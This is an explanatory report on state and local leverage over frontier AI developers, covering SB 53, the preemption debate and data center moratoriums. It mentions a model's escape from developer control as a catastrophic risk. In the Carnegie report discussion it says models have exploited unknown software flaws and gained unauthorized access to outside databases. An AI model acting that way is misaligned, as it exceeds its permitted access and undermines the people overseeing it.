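# State and local power over frontier AI developers

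## Where frontier AI developers are and what states and cities can govern

State and local governments in the United States regulate companies' buildings, employment contracts, electricity supply, corporate charters and many of their sales. The companies that build the most capable AI systems need all of these, including unusually large amounts of land and electricity. This gives some states, counties and cities leverage over them, although the governments with the most leverage are not always the ones that care about how an AI model behaves.

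Such a company is usually called a frontier developer. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and defines the term as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The leading American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon train models too, but they matter here mainly because they own data centers, some of which other developers use.

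### Offices in one region, computers in others

OpenAI and Anthropic both have their head offices in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) reported in August that each had leased roughly a million square feet there over two years, making OpenAI the city's second-largest office tenant and Anthropic its fourth-largest. Google, the largest tenant, has its headquarters in Silicon Valley, as does Meta. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, also has a large research staff in London. By contrast, the rocket company SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, lists its head office as Starbase, Texas, in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

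How concentrated the AI industry looks depends on the measure, but by money it is extremely concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area Council Economic Institute (2026) found that companies there received 75% of American AI funding in 2025 and 60% of the world's. AI companies have raised $578 billion in venture capital since 2019, and the property firm CBRE puts the region's share at about 80%. *Unicorn Market Cap 2026* (Gil, 2026), an investor's count, places 91% of the world's private AI market value within an hour's radius in the Bay Area. That count leaves out public companies such as Google and Meta, and a few huge valuations weigh heavily in it.

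Counts of workers show less geographic concentration. CBRE's *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026) found 98,699 workers with AI skills in the Bay Area in June 2026, ahead of New York with 67,949 and Seattle with 41,591. The Bay Area total is about 13% of the 751,000 such workers in the United States and Canada. But most of these workers do not train frontier models, and narrower measures show more concentration in San Francisco. The city has over 40% of the country's open AI jobs, according to hiring data that Fortune cites. The corridor from SoMa to Mission Bay accounts for a quarter of the country's active AI office demand, and The Next Web's *AI now wants half of America's tech office space* describes it as where the model-building laboratories cluster.

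The computers are elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers, mostly American, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment. Texas has 15 of them, Ohio and Virginia seven each, Nebraska and Iowa four each. The five largest by power are these:

| Data center | State | Owner | Megawatts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI (xAI's current name) | 1,246 |
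| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 824 |
| Meta Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 |

The order of the largest AI data centers is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, put Colossus 2 second at 946 megawatts, but Epoch expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time. None of the top five is in California, and no plausible error in the estimates would change that. Google's main clusters are around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio. In the Columbus suburb of New Albany, Google and Meta have sites across the street from each other, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

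Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argues that companies choose where to build mainly based on access to power, and that they favor Texas, the Midwest and the South because natural gas is plentiful there and regulation is lighter. They also need land, and the Abilene campus covers 875 acres. Being close to users or researchers matters very little. A signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. A researcher in San Francisco can run an experiment in Indiana without noticing the distance.

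### Five ties between a company and a place

Five things tie a developer to a jurisdiction: people, computing capacity, electricity, a corporate charter and customers. Each involves different officials, and some are easier to move than others.

A developer's staff tie it to the state whose employment law covers them and to the city that taxes and permits their offices. If the board votes to move the head office, researchers can refuse to go, and in San Francisco a rival that could hire them is often a few streets away.

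The county or city controls the land that data centers are built on, but its officials often deal with a landlord rather than the AI developer. Oracle owns the Abilene site that OpenAI uses. Amazon built the New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, according to DC Radar's *Every data center we're tracking*, and still owns it. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. A permit condition binds the owner, so it affects the developer only through their contract with the owner. Epoch AI concedes that outsiders often cannot tell for certain who is using a finished data center.

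Control over a data center's electricity also usually depends on its location, but it lies with different officials, those at the utility and the public body that supervises it. In some states, an energy commission decides where large consumers may connect to the grid. *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, in The Regulatory Review, treats this as a power to dictate where data centers go. Companies can reduce their dependence on the grid by generating their own electricity. The plan in Abilene was to start with gas turbines at the site and connect to the grid later.

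A charter is the legal document that creates a corporation, and the state that grants it supplies the law on how directors must behave. Granting the charter can also give a state leverage, as it did with OpenAI. The company's parent, OpenAI, Inc., is a Delaware nonprofit, and OpenAI at first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plan for more than a year. OpenAI changed it after Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, according to the Delaware Attorney General's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). Under the new plan, the nonprofit kept control of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against stockholders' returns. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding*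 (2025) sets out Bonta's conditions, and OpenAI also pledged to remain in California, KPBS (2025) reported. The two officials could bargain with OpenAI because it began as a charity, and attorneys general supervise charities. Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but no charity controls it, so attorneys general cannot bargain with it on the same basis.

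Having customers in a state gives that state the broadest basis for regulating a developer. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where the company has its staff or computers or where it is chartered, so a developer that moved every employee to Texas would still meet it. California would need some connection to the company before a court let it enforce the law. The obvious connection is sales to Californians, which a company could end only by giving up those sales.

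For three developers, the main ties look like this:

| Tie | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (head office) | San Francisco | San Francisco | Starbase, Texas (parent company) |
| Computing capacity (largest site) | Abilene, Texas | New Carlisle, Indiana | Memphis, Tennessee |
| Electricity | Texas | Indiana | Tennessee |
| Charter | Delaware | Delaware | Texas (parent company) |
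| Customers | Every state | Every state | Every state |

Leaving customers aside, no state has more than two of the ties to any one company. California has the researchers of OpenAI and Anthropic but not their largest data centers. Indiana has Anthropic's largest site but few of the people who decide what runs on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, argues that California has "both the capability and responsibility" to help keep the technology safe because it is home to many leading AI companies. California does have that capability, mostly because the companies have people and customers there.

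### Who may govern what

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can preempt, or displace, state rules by expressly banning them or by regulating a subject so completely that it leaves no room for them. Courts will also set aside a state rule that conflicts with a federal one. Under its own text, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract with a frontier developer. There is dispute over how much state law federal action has displaced so far.

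Subject to federal law, states have the broadest authority of any level of government. Congress may legislate only under powers listed in the Constitution, but a state has a general power, traditionally called the police power, to pass laws for the health, safety and welfare of its people. Building codes, the licensing of doctors and most employment law rest on it. A state legislature can therefore regulate AI developers without a special source of authority, as long as its laws do not conflict with federal law or exceed the constitutional limits on burdening trade between states.

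Cities and counties have much less power than states because they hold only the powers their state gives them. In some states, a city needs specific permission for each thing it does. Others grant home rule, a standing power to legislate on local matters. California is a home-rule state, and its constitution lets cities and counties pass local safety and sanitary ordinances that do not conflict with the state's general laws. It also gives cities with their own charters, such as San Francisco, extra freedom in municipal affairs, but state law overrides conflicting charter city laws on matters of statewide concern.

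States use that superiority both to leave data center decisions to local governments and to take them away. In Utah, the Box Elder County Commission could vote on its own to advance a 40,000-acre data center, despite local protests. West Virginia's counties and municipalities may not limit the creation of data centers "in any way", as The Regulatory Review quotes the statute, so they can no longer bargain over the use of land within their borders.

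SB 53 contains a narrower bar. While it requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, it also cancels any local rule that a city, county or local agency adopted on or after January 1, 2025, if the rule is "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" in their management of catastrophic risk. The cutoff falls almost nine months before Newsom signed the law, so a city could not have slipped in ahead of it. And "catastrophic risk" has a precise meaning. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of one of these kinds:

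- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of the developer or user

San Francisco therefore cannot require OpenAI to pass a city audit for bioweapons risk. Its city attorney also cannot sue for the law's civil penalties, because only the state attorney general can. These limits matter more in San Francisco than similar ones would elsewhere, because few cities have as many frontier laboratories within their jurisdiction.

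SB 53's bar still leaves cities with many powers. Zoning, building permits, business taxes, noise limits and water connections apply to developers as they do to law firms or warehouses, and none of them specifically concerns catastrophic risk. Cities can also regulate smaller harms from AI, such as discrimination in hiring software, as far as other state law allows. The wording of SB 53 does not settle whether a city could refuse to buy from developers that had not completed a particular catastrophic-risk test. A developer could argue that the policy was a forbidden "rule", and the city could argue that it was choosing a supplier like any other customer.

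### Leverage as a comparison of costs

Leverage is a government's ability to change a company's conduct by withholding, delaying or attaching conditions to something the company needs. Legal authority is only part of it. A company that faces a demand can comply, fight in court or in politics, or leave. It will comply when complying is less burdensome than fighting or leaving, so the easier of those two alternatives limits what the government can obtain. The demand may have nothing to do with AI. For example, a county can use its leverage to get a new water main without learning anything about the models that run at the site.

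Suppose, using invented numbers, that a city imposes a rule that would cost a developer $40 million to obey. Leaving would cost $500 million in broken leases and lost staff. Suing would cost $10 million in fees, with an even chance of losing and having to obey anyway, for an expected cost of $10 million plus half of $40 million, or $30 million. The developer therefore sues. The high cost of leaving gives the city no extra leverage because its legal footing is weak. At those odds, the city could impose at most $20 million in costs before suing became cheaper than obeying.

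Now suppose the city also controls a permit the developer needs, and going without it during a year in court would cost the developer $60 million. Fighting would then cost $90 million, so the developer complies. The most the city could impose rises from $20 million to $140 million, although the law and the judge are the same.

A county has less leverage over a data center that has not been built. If the company has spent $15 million on land options and design, it loses only that sum by leaving, and it will leave rather than accept a $40 million condition if another county offers the same electric power on easier terms. Leaving becomes very expensive once the company has put up a $2 billion building, but by then the county has usually issued the permit it could have withheld.

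## The case for state leadership and the case for one national rule

Even if a state can make a developer comply, it may not be the right government to do so. California has a frontier AI law in force, New York and Illinois have enacted similar ones, and opponents want Congress to replace all three with a single national rule. The dispute crosses party lines. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the leading House bill for a national rule. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preempting the states a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

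The two camps agree on much of what a rule should contain. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, endorses mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Trahan's office calls the three states' laws "leading" and has proposed writing them into federal law. The camps disagree mostly about which government should write the rule and whether other governments may then add to it.

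### The case for state leadership

Supporters of state action first point out that Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. RealClearMarkets' *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI* (2025) argued in June that preemption would be easier to understand if Congress were moving toward a framework of its own, and that only state legislatures were then checking the industry's influence. Three weeks later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Since then, the main attempts to override state laws have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out in late November that none of these is a statute.

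They also cite the federal government's displacement of state regulators in banking. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, barred states from enforcing consumer protection laws against nationally chartered banks, which were major funders of subprime lenders. Lisa Madigan, a former attorney general of Illinois, later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the office had been zealous in blocking the states and lax in protecting consumers. The Regulatory Review's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism* (2025) argues that fraud spread because no state could step in. Congress later narrowed the office's power to preempt state law. The comparison holds only if a federal AI regulator would be equally passive.

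It would not be unusual for states to act before the federal government. Tech Policy Press' *States Are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* credits states with the earliest safety standards for household chemicals, buildings and the electrical grid.

California bases its claim to lead on its closeness to the companies. Governor Gavin Newsom's office has said that the state "will play a pivotal role in defining that future", in a statement quoted in the R Street Institute's *California Needs AI*. When New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced a law on AI in advertising, she said New York was "setting the rules of the road instead of letting AI run the show."

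Being near AI experts has had some practical value for California. In September 2024, Newsom vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047, and asked scholars from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, to advise the state. They delivered the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025, and SB 53 became law that September. But these experts work at universities, think tanks and companies, so a state agency still needs its own staff who can judge what a developer sends it.

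Another argument for state leadership is that early state laws produce evidence. Regulators of a fast-moving technology risk writing useless rules if they act before they have evidence, and acting too late to prevent harm if they wait for it. Bommasani and colleagues, who take this dilemma from an international scientific report on AI safety, recommend laws that generate information by requiring developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents, and by protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers. They add that early choices tend to last, as the design of the internet did. They also cite the tobacco industry, where the suppression of independent research weakened state efforts to protect consumers, though they do not attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers.

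Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, apply this reasoning to SB 53. They describe a law that lets developers design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence for those practices, and empowers officials to check it. California's experience could give Congress "real-world evidence" for a federal law. They consider this more urgent than a year earlier because models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The Carnegie report does not independently confirm the California report, because Scott Singer was a lead writer of both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie one. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic.

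Finally, supporters argue that states can legislate without creating fifty different sets of rules. A state can copy another's law, and Ziosi and colleagues report that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. If ten more states used the same template, a developer could prepare one safety plan and file it in all thirteen. Bommasani and colleagues want states to pioneer policies, keep their standards aligned, and leave open "critical pathways for federal action" so that they can give way once Congress protects consumers to a comparable degree.

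### The case for one national rule

Advocates of a national rule start from the fact that a developer trains a model at great expense and offers the same model in every state. Their favorite comparison is with pork. California's standards for pig farming changed practices around the country because its market is so large, but farmers could in theory have kept the pigs for California in separate pens. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI training does not allow such separation. A similar article in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that training a second frontier model to suit the Bay Area would cost roughly a billion dollars, and that nobody could afford fifty training runs that may each take several months. Any state rule that changes how a developer trains a model therefore changes the model that everyone else gets.

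The objection to this is democratic as well as economic, since people in Ohio cannot vote out a California legislator. Testifying for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, at the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer wrote that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." He argues that the old defense of states as laboratories, in which each tries a policy and the others learn from it, fails when one or two large states bind everyone. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another pro-market group, made the same point to Reason: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." Will Rinehart of AEI told the magazine that any comprehensive California law would probably become the national standard because so many AI companies are based there and the market is so big.

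Another argument for one national rule is the burden of meeting different duties in different states. In November 2025, President Trump called for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares the states to the tollbooths that slowed shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany, where each toll might have been bearable but a boat had to pay all of them.

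This affects small companies most because legal work costs about the same whatever a company's size. If following each state's rules cost $100,000 a year, for example, complying in ten states would cost $1 million. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual sales and 20% for one with $5 million. Liz O'Bagy, writing for the industry group TechNet, says that more than 1,000 state AI bills are throttling investment and burdening small business.

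The evidence for the size of this cost is weak. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate does not measure what companies spend on compliance. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, about 12%.

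Advocates also argue that the gravest risks are national, because a model that helped someone build a biological weapon would threaten people far outside the state whose law covered it. They see competition with China as a national matter too. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June 2026 draft of the House bill, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office. The Institute for Law & AI makes a different argument for federal legislation. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable, the company in practice had to withdraw it from the public. The institute concluded that Washington was in effect already licensing models and urgently needed a statute for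 doing so.

The federal government has, or could have, better means of judging such risks than the states. The intelligence agencies hold classified information about what hostile governments and groups are attempting, which state officials do not ordinarily see. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models. According to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the center, up from the current $15 million, and let it hire technical experts above normal federal pay. Under the draft, CAISI would also have worked with the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. Fifty states could hardly each build such a center, and there may not be enough qualified testers to staff them all.

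Supporters of a single national rule disagree about what it should require. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", while Trahan and Obernolte's bill would fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it unifies the law and preempts the states. Some supporters would accept strict federal duties in exchange for uniformity, while others want uniformity mainly because they expect the duties to be lighter.

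### A federal minimum that states may exceed

A middle position is that Congress should preempt state law with a floor, which would let states demand more of developers than federal law does but not less. A ceiling would stop them from demanding more. If federal law gave developers ten days to report a serious incident, for example, a floor would let a state require a report within three days but not allow thirty. The ten-day rule would apply automatically in a state with no law of its own.

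Trahan moved toward this view during 2026. Her June draft with Obernolte would have displaced state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it turned the existing floor into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said any such bill "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced in July, was narrower but still set a ceiling. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) says the bill would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and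 verification, or incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published a revised summary that adopts "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive.

A floor addresses the state side's main fear, that weak federal enforcement would leave nobody in charge. Trahan's office had already addressed part of that fear in June by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standard, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". It cited the Clean Air Act and the federal law on children's online privacy as models. But a shared right to enforce a rule is of little use if the rule is too weak, and a floor lets a state pass a stricter one.

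A federal floor does much less for uniformity. Developers would know the least that any state could require, but not the most. The California effect, in which a company follows one large state's rule everywhere because separate practices cost more, would also continue. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, 17 states and the District of Columbia have adopted California's stricter car emissions standards, which cover more than 40% of the American car market and in effect set the national standard. A floor therefore wouldn't resolve the objection that California is governing people in other states.

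A "more protective" test would also be hard to draft, because officials or judges would have to compare laws that differ in more than one way. A state might require audits twice a year but only of the two largest developers, while a federal law requires annual audits of ten. Which law is more protective would depend on how much of the danger comes from the two largest developers.

Obernolte has long favored another compromise, dividing authority by subject. He told Route Fifty in *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026) that states should have a "lane" in AI regulation, but that the federal government needs to define it first. The July bill would have divided authority this way, letting states keep their general laws, protections for minors, rules for the businesses and people that use AI, and control of their own purchasing. A state could have regulated how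 a hospital uses a model to diagnose patients, but it could not have ordered the developer to undergo an extra audit for catastrophic risk.

Which compromise passes, if any, will depend on politics as well as merit. The House will have a Democratic majority from January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that a bill must also survive the veto of a president who wants light regulation. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) warned in August that the fight over preemption could stop Congress from passing legislation that the country needs either way. Without a federal law, the states would lead by default.

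### How each side answers the other

The state side's best reply to the pork argument is that it doesn't fit SB 53, which is mainly a disclosure law. A company writes one safety plan, which people in any state can read, and doesn't have to train a second model. Other states can still pass different laws. This is a good answer for disclosure rules, but it gets weaker as a state moves beyond disclosure and starts regulating how developers build their models. Another essay in Lawfare gives the example of a duty to take "reasonable care" in developing a model. Nobody has settled what that means, so trial courts in one state could decide how companies train models for the whole country.

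Supporters of state leadership can answer the complaint about small companies by pointing to SB 53's revenue threshold, which exempts startups from its heavier duties. The complaint is fairer against another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office objected that AB 2013 has no size threshold, so it covers startups and open-source developers as well as the largest laboratories.

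SB 53 makes it awkward for California to argue against a uniform national rule, because the law overrides the rules of the state's own cities on catastrophic risk. The legislature evidently thought that having too many rule-makers would do harm. California's defenders can reply that the state replaced local rules with its own law, whereas Congress has so far put nothing in place of the state rules.

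The hardest fact for supporters of one national rule to answer is that Congress has not acted. The Lawfare essay replies that conflicting state laws would obstruct commerce and speech across state lines even if Congress is slow. That may be true, but it shows only that state laws do some harm, and having no rule could do more. A better answer is that a federal law could do things that SB 53 does not. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, anywhere in the country. This answer supports a statute that both preempts and replaces state laws, but not the December 2025 executive order, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws before Congress had put anything in their place.

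Supporters of one national rule have a stronger reply to the claim about evidence. If developers follow California's rule everywhere, there are no unaffected developers to compare them with. If serious incidents fell after SB 53, researchers would struggle to tell whether the law was responsible or the models had improved. Researchers can still learn which practices developers disclose under the law, what incidents they report and how much work the reports take. Congress could use this information about how the law operates, but it doesn't prove that the law makes anyone safer.

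The federal government's testing staff is a weaker argument for one national rule than it first appears. The $100 million for CAISI was only a proposal, and a state as rich as California might be able to afford a center with $15 million. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that without federal workers to enforce the June draft it would be "just words on paper". But while California could hire testers, it could not give itself access to classified intelligence about who is trying to misuse the models.

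### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much one state's voters should be able to affect everyone else. Much of it turns on facts that evidence could settle, at least in part:

- **Conduct.** Do state laws change how developers test and release models, or do developers mainly publish what they were already doing? If little changes, both the benefits that supporters expect and the burdens that opponents fear are small.
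- **Convergence.** Do the laws of California, New York and Illinois require the same things, so that one set of documents satisfies all three? Copying a template reduces variation only if later legislatures leave it mostly alone.
- **Cost.** How much do these laws cost the developers they actually cover, and how much reaches smaller firms? Counts of bills and forecasts of tax revenue do not answer this.
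- **Federal alternatives.** Would Congress pass a comparable law if the states stood aside, or does it act only because they have not? The sponsors built their June draft partly from state laws, which suggests that state action helped to shape it, but not that Congress will pass it.
- **Capacity.** Which government has people who can read a developer's safety report and find what is wrong with it? Federal access to intelligence matters most for weapons and foreign attackers, and less for checking whether a company followed its own published plan.
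- **Competition.** Do state duties delay American models by enough to help Chinese developers? A reporting requirement that takes a few employees a month would have a very different effect from a rule that holds up a training run.

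## The case for withholding land, power and water, and the case against

Much of the public pressure on AI companies is about data centers, not about whether states or the federal government should write the rules for models. Residents, environmental groups and some members of Congress want governments to refuse the land, electricity and water that data centers need. Some want to protect neighbors from costs, some want a better deal for the community, and some want to stop construction until Congress regulates AI itself.

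### Costs, benefits and a freeze

Most local campaigns are about how data centers affect residents, for example through water use and electricity bills. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, to discuss a billion-dollar data center reportedly for Meta. Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. The township adopted a six-month moratorium, and the developer later withdrew. The article argues that the water complaint is exaggerated, since factories and farms use far more water, but it takes the worry about electricity bills more seriously.

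These campaigns seek moratoriums to allow time to write local rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, recommends in *Moratoriums* a pause of at least 180 days so that residents can learn about a project and respond. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and then banned those above 12,500. A company can satisfy a town like Groton by covering the costs or by leaving, and neither affects its models.

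Other officials want data centers, but on better terms. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, offers faster permits, tax incentives and coordinated state support to developers who accept his standards on power supply, wages and community benefits. Depp (2026) criticizes the scheme in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* and explains that a developer can decline it and apply for ordinary permits. None of the terms Depp describes concerns how a model behaves.

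This willingness to bargain is more common among governors than outright opposition. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) classified the positions of 34 governors elected in November and found that 59% favored regulation or conditional development, while 35% favored bans or moratoriums. Three of the new Democratic governors have promised to reexamine data center expansion. Quiroz-Gutierrez expects this to lead technology companies to negotiate (*Democrat wins will slow data center construction*, 2026).

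The most ambitious campaigners connect data centers to the technology they run. A data center that does not harm its neighbors may still run software that an employer uses against workers or a landlord uses against tenants. For this reason, the AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* argues for regulating data centers and their technology together.

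The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* also calls for a national pause, because local ones push projects toward places with weaker rules. It cites a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it affects the same air and water. States, towns and utility commissions would use the time-limited pause to write their own rules. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) shows how widely the demand for a national halt had spread by June.

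### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bills

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York followed in June with a House version that had nine cosponsors. Unlike AI Now's proposal, the freeze would have no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it:

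- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
- Workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent job losses.
- New data centers do not raise consumers' bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and create union jobs.
- Affected communities can approve or reject each project.

The Senate bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", which it doesn't define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objects in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that many ordinary cloud facilities would meet that test. AI made up only about a quarter of data center work in 2025.

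The freeze is also stricter than a ban on new projects. Construction could not "commence or proceed", so work on half-built campuses would have to stop, as would upgrades to existing sites. The bill does not define an upgrade, but it counts server racks as part of a data center, so a court might well treat replacing old chips with faster ones as an upgrade.

To keep the work from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, notes in *AISN #71* that no country currently has such laws, so the ban would cover all American exports of AI chips.

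The sponsors proposed the pause "to give democracy a chance to catch up", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office. That announcement listed "the future of humanity" among the things at stake. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from her House office, listed "long-term economic and social stability" instead.

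Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, but the idea has gained support. In July, Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, threatened a national moratorium if his party won the House, according to *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers. On November 17, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national halt, as *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (News From The States, 2026) reported.

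Supporters of a data center ban or moratorium probably do not have the votes in Congress. Data Center Watch found that only 23% of the Democrats elected to Congress, and 3% of the Republicans, supported one at any level of government. Axios asked likely Democratic presidential candidates about Bernie Sanders's broader proposal to halt AI, and none embraced it (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026).

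### The objections

The mildest criticism is that a pause produces no information by itself. Estimates of data centers' effects on water supplies and electricity prices vary greatly because companies keep much of the data private. A council that waits six months without obtaining that data will have learned little. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) accepts pauses that officials use to gather facts and negotiate with companies and residents. During New York's one-year pause on state environmental permits for large data centers, the state's environmental agency must at least identify possible new rules. The Sanders bill would go further by requiring public quarterly reports on each AI data center's energy, water, emissions and jobs, backed by subpoenas and inspections, but the reports would not have to include anything about the models.

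More basically, a local board can measure noise at a property line, but it has no staff who can test an AI model and no legal standard for a safe one. Its voters aren't asking for such a standard either. The blogger Andy Masley, who worries about advanced AI but disputes many environmental claims against data centers, cites a Heatmap poll that let opponents of data centers give their reasons in their own words. Very few gave a reason related to AI safety. Purser wants Congress to regulate AI directly, starting with a federal institute that could require tests of frontier models.

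Opponents also argue that construction moves elsewhere. A developer that withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, later proposed a similar one a hundred miles away in Stokes County. Singapore stopped approving data centers from 2019 to 2022, and Purser notes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* calls a state's control over data centers "largely an illusion" for this reason.

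Many of the same opponents say that moratoriums help China. R Street's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* describes New York's pause as a setback in the national competition, and ITIF's *New York's Data Center Moratorium Risks Slowing America's AI Future* (2026) warns about pushing investment overseas. The two objections fit together poorly, because if a project leaves New York for Ohio, New York loses the tax revenue but the United States loses very little. The argument about China is much stronger against a national freeze, which would leave a company no other state to go to. The export ban in the Sanders bill would keep American chips from following the work abroad, but it could not stop China from making its own chips, which Purser argues long-lasting controls encourage it to do.

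A freeze would also favor companies that already have data centers. Google would keep the ones it has built, while a new competitor would have to rent computing capacity, possibly from Google.

Some communities want data centers. Maine's legislature passed a statewide freeze, but the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for a project with strong local support. The electrical workers' union credits data centers with a new generation of jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before*. But in Festus, Missouri, several council members lost their positions after approving a data center, even though it would create 150 jobs.

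### From delayed buildings to safer models

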